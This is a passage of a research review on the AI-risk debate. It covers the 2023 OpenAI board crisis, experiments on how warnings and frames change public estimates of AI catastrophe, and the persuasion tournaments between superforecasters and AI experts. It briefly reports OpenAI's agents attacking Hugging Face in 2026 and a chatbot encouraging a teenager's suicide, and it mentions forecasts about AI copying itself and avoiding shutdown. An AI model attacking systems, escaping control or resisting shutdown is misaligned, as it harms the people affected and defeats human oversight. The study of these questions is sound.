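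The board had the legal power to fire Altman but not enough support. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

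Many outsiders believed, on poor evidence, that the dismissal was an effective altruist coup against a dangerous technology. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concern about the safety or speed of the company's work. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about safety procedures. Whatever their motives, the directors couldn't enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed. Opponents of the companies could now point to a case in which the most formal kind of inside control had failed.

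Insiders could instead conclude that OpenAI was the wrong company. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, both left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month.

### How 2026 changed the dispute

Few of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* favoured a pause campaign, but the events of 2026 have made it easier to argue for opposing the companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, opponents could say that a company with its own safety staff had failed to contain its systems, and insiders could reply that such failures are why companies need those staff. The attack supports both points, but it counts against relying on a company's own precautions alone.

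In September Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and Sam Altman agreed, so the two camps are no longer divided by whether they want a slowdown and now differ more over who should enforce it. People who trust the companies can see the statements as a success for the insiders who spent years arguing for a slowdown. People who don't can reply that an executive's promise isn't binding, and look instead to proposals such as Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

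It has also become easier to do large-scale research without joining a company. Geoffrey Irving's well-funded new organisation can offer safety researchers an alternative to a job at an AI lab. But the rise in Anthropic's value gives its employees more reason to stay, because they have more to lose by leaving and can donate more if they stay.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, while Evan Hubinger stayed despite his own public warning. Which of them chose better depends on how Anthropic would behave without people like Hubinger, and on whether more resignations like Coxon's would make governments act.

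## What arguments and frames do to public belief in experiments

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested ways of presenting the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. People tend to rate a catastrophe as somewhat more likely after reading or hearing the argument. Most of the tests were small or lacked a proper comparison group, and they measured opinions only minutes or hours later. When campaigners asked people which messages would make them act, those about jobs and children came first and those about extinction came last.

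### Whether a warning changes what people think

In the simplest experiments, researchers ask people for an estimate, show them something and ask again. Alexia Georgiadis used this method in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about such risks. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, with a different news article or video in every survey. Across all 500 people, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

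Georgiadis also asked people to list events that could cause extinction. On average, 40 per cent either ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This figure leaves out anyone who moved AI down the list, so part of it may reflect normal variation in people's answers. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, but people were asked the same question again just after watching a warning about extinction, so they could have guessed what answer the researcher hoped for.

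A randomised experiment reduces these problems by choosing at random who sees the message. The groups should then be alike on average, so if their answers later differ, the message is the likely reason. In Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing existential harm.

A newer randomised experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), used much longer texts. The researchers paid Americans to read one of five packets of three articles and answer questions before and after. They collected 815 usable responses between January and May 2026. Four of the packets explained language models or recommendation systems neutrally. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained extracts from published articles about catastrophic risks and other major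 harms from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons.

The Doomsday packet substantially changed readers' answers to questions about whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. This is fairly strong evidence that reading about the dangers can change opinions, because the other four groups also read several pages about AI and answered the same kinds of question. However, the Doomsday group had only 97 people. The researchers also dropped anyone who failed a reading test, which removed 3 per cent of that group and about 10 per cent of the others, so the remaining groups may have differed slightly.

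Hou and her colleagues included the Doomsday packet only to check that their method could detect a change. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI as if it were a person affects readers' opinions. For example, one version of a neutral article said that nobody understands how the models "think", while another said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The difference had little or no effect. In a single sitting, a text's claims seem to matter far more than the humanlike language that critics of AI-risk communities often object to.

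These results are not evidence that the claims are true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories so successfully that the researchers had to correct participants before they left.

### Arguments with and without counterarguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI researchers, tested individual arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. Katja Grace and Nathan Young first asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then showed each person one of eleven short arguments, asked how compelling it was, and asked for the probability again. Grace calls the polls "small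 and scrappy" and did not check the results carefully.

In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it also said they had found the argument fairly compelling, which was confusing. Grace and Young noticed that they had listed counterarguments under each argument. They removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth polls, and estimates then went up overall.

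The rise in the big poll was small. The average estimate went up by "about 1.3%", which probably means percentage points, from 24 per cent. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their answer had tossed a coin to decide the direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7 per cent of the time. The fall in the first poll is harder to put down to luck, since coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1 per cent of the time.

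Counterarguments therefore appear to have a larger effect than the arguments, but this comes from comparing polls that Grace and Young ran at different times. A stronger test would randomly give people in one poll the argument alone or the argument with its counterarguments. One reader suggested also adding a reply to each counterargument, since people may lower their estimate just because they learn that an objection exists. Live conversation might be an even better test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people exchanged messages with a human or an AI for up to ten turns, so they could raise their own objections and get an answer.

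One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. If the public can't easily tell a real argument from an irrelevant one, how compelling people find a message is a poor guide to whether they have followed its reasoning.

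The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes going out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with its own aims ranked lower. The argument from expert opinion ranked last, which surprised Grace because people worried about AI use it so often. A reader suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates towards the 5 per cent that the text gave as an example of an expert's estimate, since the average participant had started far above that.

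For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly gave 100 people one of four short texts and asked how it had changed their concern about AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 2 per cent said they were less. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, expert warnings came second, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally came last. Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety, and a fifth of his participants were friends and family. The survey offered three answers for increased concern but only one for decreased concern, and it had no control group that answered without reading a text.

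Neither ranking of arguments deserves much trust, because each argument had so few readers. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a pair of experiments on other policy risks, aimed for 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). By the same formula, Wilson's 25 readers per text were enough to detect only a very large difference, of about 0.8, and AI Impacts' roughly 45 readers per argument were enough to detect one of about 0.6. Useful differences between arguments could easily be smaller than either.

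### A talk at Harvard

The largest reported change came from an audience that was already worried. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. After about 35 minutes, the audience asked questions.

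*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys that attendees took on arriving and leaving. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent and the median from 50 to 70 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

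People who had known less about the subject moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results show only that, among people interested enough to attend and fill in both surveys, many more raised their estimate that evening than lowered it, and that chance is a very unlikely explanation. Without a control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on something else, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates to be polite to the speaker or because of the mood in the room. Anonymous answers make this less likely but don't rule it out.

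We can also learn little about the general public from this audience. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters who saw the same sentence in a 2023 poll. Only one of the 89 had never heard the argument. Kestin and Soares conclude that such events work best on newcomers, but the group with the largest change had 15 people. They also waited until after the event to ask how much people had known beforehand, and those who had just changed their minds might have remembered knowing less than they really had.

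Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin raised objections, but fell in the AI Impacts poll that listed counterarguments. The results may have differed because Soares could reply to each objection, while nobody could reply to the counterarguments listed under the poll's text. The two audiences were too different to tell.

### Why the mean and the median moved differently

The median answer among the 89 people rose by 20 points, which sounds much more impressive than the 6-point rise in their mean answer. The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest.

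Suppose five people answer 30, 30, 50, 70 and 70 per cent. The mean and the median are both 50. If the third person switches to 70, the middle answer becomes 70, so the median rises by 20 points. The mean rises by only 4, to 54.

The Harvard survey made such jumps more likely because attendees had to choose one of seven ranges. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range, so anything between 40 and 60 per cent counted as 50, and anything between 60 and 80 counted as 70. A change in someone's real estimate from 59 to 61 would therefore count as a 20-point rise, while a change from 41 to 59 would count as no change. The median could only move from one midpoint to another, so its 20-point rise means that the middle person crossed into the next range. For this survey, the mean is the better summary, along with the share of people who didn't change their answer, which was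 61 per cent.

The mean can also overstate the typical person's estimate. In the AI Impacts polls, the mean was 24 per cent before anyone saw an argument, while the median was 11 per cent, because a minority gave very high estimates.

### How the answer format changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some people to type a number, some to move a slider and some to press a button for a range. People who used the slider changed their answer more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. If so, some of them appeared to change their minds when they hadn't.

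People who used the buttons gave much lower probabilities from the start. Two of the buttons read "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", and Young thinks these made a low answer seem more acceptable. At Harvard the lowest option was "under 5 per cent", and four of the seven options were for 40 per cent or more, which may have had the opposite effect. Anyone there who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 4 per cent, and both answers counted as 2.5 per cent.

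The format of a question matters most when probabilities are very small. In a survey discussed under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about a forecasting tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower as odds than as percentages. A gap of that size would turn 2 per cent into one in 50 million. Few people could firmly believe both numbers, so respondents probably have a vague sense that extinction is unlikely and write "2 per cent" in one survey and "one in millions" in another because each looks suitably small.

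People also worry more about a danger when somebody else brings it up. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that only about 7 per cent of American and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys mentioned AI when they listed possible causes of extinction themselves. When Georgiadis asked participants in her study directly, they put the chance of AI causing extinction at 13.5 per cent on average. Campaigners can therefore present the public as alarmed or as hardly thinking about the subject, depending on which kind of question they quote.

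A change measured with the same question and format is therefore better evidence than a comparison between two surveys. Even then, the slider could have produced an effect as small as the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll.

### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners need the issue to be salient enough for people to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from a campaign agency and a think tank.

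The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling much more often than as least compelling, and scores zero if they pick it equally often as both.

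Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero.

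More than 1,000 people made 15 choices each, so the survey measured these preferences quite precisely. But the scores only compare messages with one another. The ranking would be the same whether the jobs messages led one person in ten to sign a petition or led nobody to. The ranking also depends on the three sentences about extinction that the survey used, and a better-written one might have done well. The study didn't measure whether any message changed what people believed.

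People who worry about jobs may not take political action, such as pushing for AI regulation. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about work but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

Trippenbach and his colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three ideas are well known in psychology, but Trippenbach and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants who read the Doomsday text evidently didn't reject it. People may accept a warning about catastrophe as they read it and still find unemployment a better reason to write to a politician.

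A real example might help persuade people who find extinction too remote. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe with statements by AI executives, and conservatives were unconvinced. By mid-August, Engagious had replaced those statements with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible.

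This fits the idea that people want a concrete case, but the groups were small and Engagious changed several things at once. The second script also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and said that AI is dehumanising instead of that it makes people dumber. *The As-If Machine* tests the same idea more cleanly. It randomly gave people a personalised story about a distant risk, an expert's description of it or an unrelated interactive task, and measured separately whether the risk felt close and what people thought about policy. Its topics were science funding and satellites, but the method would work for AI.

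### The dispute over near-term harms

The Seismic Foundation's results support one side of an argument among people who want stricter rules for AI. This side says that politicians act only on subjects voters care about, and that voters care about jobs and children. Rules passed for those reasons can also protect against larger dangers. A public outcry over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to a system that might escape human control. Trippenbach and his colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns such as air quality and wildlife.

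Opponents argue that campaigning on near-term harms will produce laws that address only those harms. A legislator worried about lonely teenagers can set a minimum age for chatbots and consider the problem solved, but that law would not stop a company from training a superintelligence. Trippenbach and his colleagues concede that this could happen, and that shallow measures might even calm the public without making anyone safer.

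An experiment in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) shows how strongly such laws could appeal to voters. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. They told each person about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions, chosen at random, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions of their own votes too literally. None of the positions concerned extinction, so the experiment can't show that a candidate would gain less by talking about extinction.

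Their survey also has a result that supports the first side. When they asked which harms should lead to major fines for AI companies, 70 per cent of voters chose convincing a depressed teenager to commit suicide and 69 per cent chose an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant. Voters seem about as willing to punish companies for one kind of harm as for the other, at least when the harm from a rogue system is this specific.

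Engagious likewise found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests for dangerous systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch. Anyone who thinks such measures would be enough may have little need to convince the public of the risk of extinction.

Someone who thinks governments must stop the development of superintelligence has a harder task, because public support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, 82 per cent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. But when voters had to choose between compulsory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66 per cent chose the standards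 and 21 per cent the ban. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban.

The two policies differ, since a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would start sooner than a ban on superhuman ones. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys. Even so, the gap between 82 and 21 per cent suggests that many voters who like the idea of stopping superintelligence would accept something milder. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules and job protections instead of one with no AI rules.

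The dispute over frames is therefore partly a dispute over which policies to pursue. Messages about near-term harms look like a good way to secure testing, liability and incident reporting, which most people already favour. There is no good evidence that messages about either near-term harms or extinction would secure a halt to AI development, because no experiment has compared the two on that outcome.

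### What people do afterwards

All of these studies measured what people said or chose in a survey or focus group. The table shows what each one compared.

| Study | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | the same people beforehand | chance of extinction, list of threats |
| AI Impacts | the same people beforehand, a dummy argument | chance of extinction or disempowerment |
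| Wilson | readers of other texts | change in concern and support for regulation, as people judged it themselves |
| Hou and colleagues | readers of neutral articles | views on control, jobs and safety testing |
| Kestin and Soares | the same people beforehand | chance of extinction or disempowerment, confidence, priority |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | other messages | which message would most make them act |
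| Engagious | groups that heard an earlier script | reactions while listening |
| Toscano and Stone | people told of other positions | intended vote |
| AI Policy Institute | other questions in the same survey | preferred policy |

None of these experiments surveyed the same people again a week or a month later. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but she didn't check whether hers did. If half of the increase from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent disappeared, the figure would fall to about 17 per cent, which would still be a large change for one short video. The whole increase might also disappear once people had talked to friends who disagreed.

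No one counted real petitions, donations or letters either. Doing so would cost more than another opinion survey. Suppose 2 per cent of people write to their representative after reading about extinction and 3 per cent after reading about jobs. A researcher would need nearly 4,000 readers of each message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Adding a third group that read nothing could show whether either message makes people act. Letting participants choose between writing in support of a child-safety law and a halt to superintelligence could show which policy they act for.

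## Why AI researchers and forecasters are hard to move

Members of the public often become a little more worried about AI after a few minutes of reading. Professional forecasters and AI researchers mostly don't, even when they hear the whole argument from people who believe it. In the most thorough attempt to persuade them, sceptics worked on the question for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate of the risk rose by 0.02 percentage points. The philosopher Seth Lazar had become more worried by 2026, but in response to what AI systems had started to do.

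### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The AI experts and superforecasters ended with very different estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons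 and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that two careful people who respect each other's judgement should treat a disagreement as evidence and move closer together. Their failure to do so would be puzzling if both sides had weighed the evidence impartially. Karger and colleagues suggest that people instead look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were.

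Making ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones is only weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous once it surpasses humans would do the same.

Others had simpler explanations. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument before, and that some of the "AI experts" might work on robot arms. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he was unprepared to argue with people who thought recent AI advances were hype, because he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people held that view. Another participant noticed that his team wrote fewer comments as the months went on.

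### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test these explanations. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped choose them.

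The sceptics read a long series of posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, well under half as long as the sceptics.

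The table shows how likely each group thought AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
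| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The count leaves out a sceptic who only corrected a typo. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried, and much of that change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six participants who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60 to 30 per cent. The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the fifth now thought AI somewhat more likely to take over without causing such a catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason.

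The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity, the median probability was 32 per cent in the concerned group and 1 per cent among the sceptics.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much either. At the end of the study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the paper noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

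That omission may matter, because both sides multiply probabilities but start from opposite outcomes. Suppose AI has to clear ten hurdles before it can kill everyone, with an even chance at each. The risk is then about 0.1 per cent. If humanity instead needs six safeguards to hold, each 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that at least one fails is 26 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether hurdles or safeguards are the better description.

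### What they disagreed about

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

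AI researchers and forecasters are hard to move partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone at 25 per cent could expect a one-in-five chance of falling to 6.2 per cent and a four-in-five chance of rising to 29.7 per cent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent has much less room to move. If they gave themselves more than a 10 per cent chance of one day reaching 1 per cent, their estimate should already be above 0.1 per cent. So someone who expects their estimate to change only slightly isn't necessarily being stubborn.

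The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress, or the lack of it, in making AI systems pursue the goals people want. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about real systems seeking power in harmful ways. There seems to be no published follow-up on whether they thought the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counted as such evidence.

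Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted peers would be reacting to new information. Relying on peers could also make a whole group slow to respond, if its members wait for one another.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Both groups gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

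A low estimate for this century didn't always mean a lack of concern. One sceptic argued that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Campaigners may be able to win such a person's support for regulation without changing the estimate.

The two groups' forecasts had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

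Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether that last difference was a fault. One suspected special pleading if the concerned group trusted long arguments only about AI. Another thought the group needed long arguments, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Someone replied that this was true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Believers also have a motive to keep their arguments, which imply that they are some of the most important people in history. Superforecasters may have a motive too, since their reputation rests partly on not expecting dramatic events.

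Such disagreements often survive close collaboration in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported that they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. The AI project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how the same 80 hours would affect an undecided expert.

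### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows concern standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
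|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four questions, but the questions are so closely related that they amount to fewer than four separate tests. The experts had expected the Olympiad result in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035.

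These results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. On green technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other assuming current trends would continue.

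Accuracy on these questions also barely correlated with how dangerous participants thought AI was. A sceptic who misjudged the Olympiad can reply that they always expected very capable AI this century and doubted only that it would kill everyone. That reply is reasonable, but if progress keeps beating the forecasts, it becomes harder to defend a date as late as 2450 for AI to overtake human power.

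More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. Even that answer will be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2100 are, because most evidence of skill at this kind of forecasting concerns events up to two years away. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

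### What AI researchers had heard, and what they would read

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers and asked for their reactions. Gates also looked at which readings machine-learning researchers found convincing. They preferred technical texts by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

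A difference in method described by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt may explain this preference. Engineers tend to start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers are more willing to imagine a far more advanced system and reason about what it would do. Engineers may therefore feel that a philosophical text skips the evidence. But people can prefer a text without being persuaded by it, and researchers' preferences may have changed since 2022.

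Field took common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned them into nine statements about AI. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people emailed the survey replied. The final sample of 111 was mostly academics and included about ten safety researchers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

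The clusters are groups of correlated answers, so they don't show that experts fall into two camps. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, which means one may account for as little as 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many experts must have mixed views. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

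Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | making AI reliably pursue human aims | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency to seek survival and similar subgoals, whatever the final goal | 21% | 63% |
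| Coherent extrapolated volition | having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Safety researchers knew less than other experts about some standard machine-learning methods, so each side can accuse the other of lacking relevant knowledge.

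Experts who knew the safety terms were somewhat less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The survey can't show that learning about AI safety causes concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and someone with friends in the field may pick up both its terms and its fears. The safety researchers could also account for part of the correlation, because they know the terms from their jobs and are more worried. But in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, people who had heard more about the subject did not start out more worried.

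A small experiment within Field's survey tested the effect of information more directly. It randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Only 87 people reached the experiment, or about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn a subject well.

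Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Some respondents objected to the readings' use of extrapolation, and one said that anyone with a scientific brain knows that trends can't predict the future. The tournament's results count against that objection, since continuing the current trend worked at least as well as individual judgement. But those results cover only a few years, and the method worked partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

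### What has changed experts' minds

Some academics avoided the subject because of the people who raised it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that colleagues were suspicious, as if someone were trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. More students want to work in the field, but the money and jobs on offer could explain that without any change in belief.

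Seth Lazar's change of mind is better documented. He used to think that researchers might never build systems powerful enough to damage civilisation by themselves. La Nación reports that in September 2026 he named two developments that had made him less confident of this. The first was models that reason through problems, and the second came in late 2025, when AI agents began to work properly and researchers started talking about AI that could build better versions of itself. These developments made him worry about rogue agents, though he still finds extinction too large a leap.

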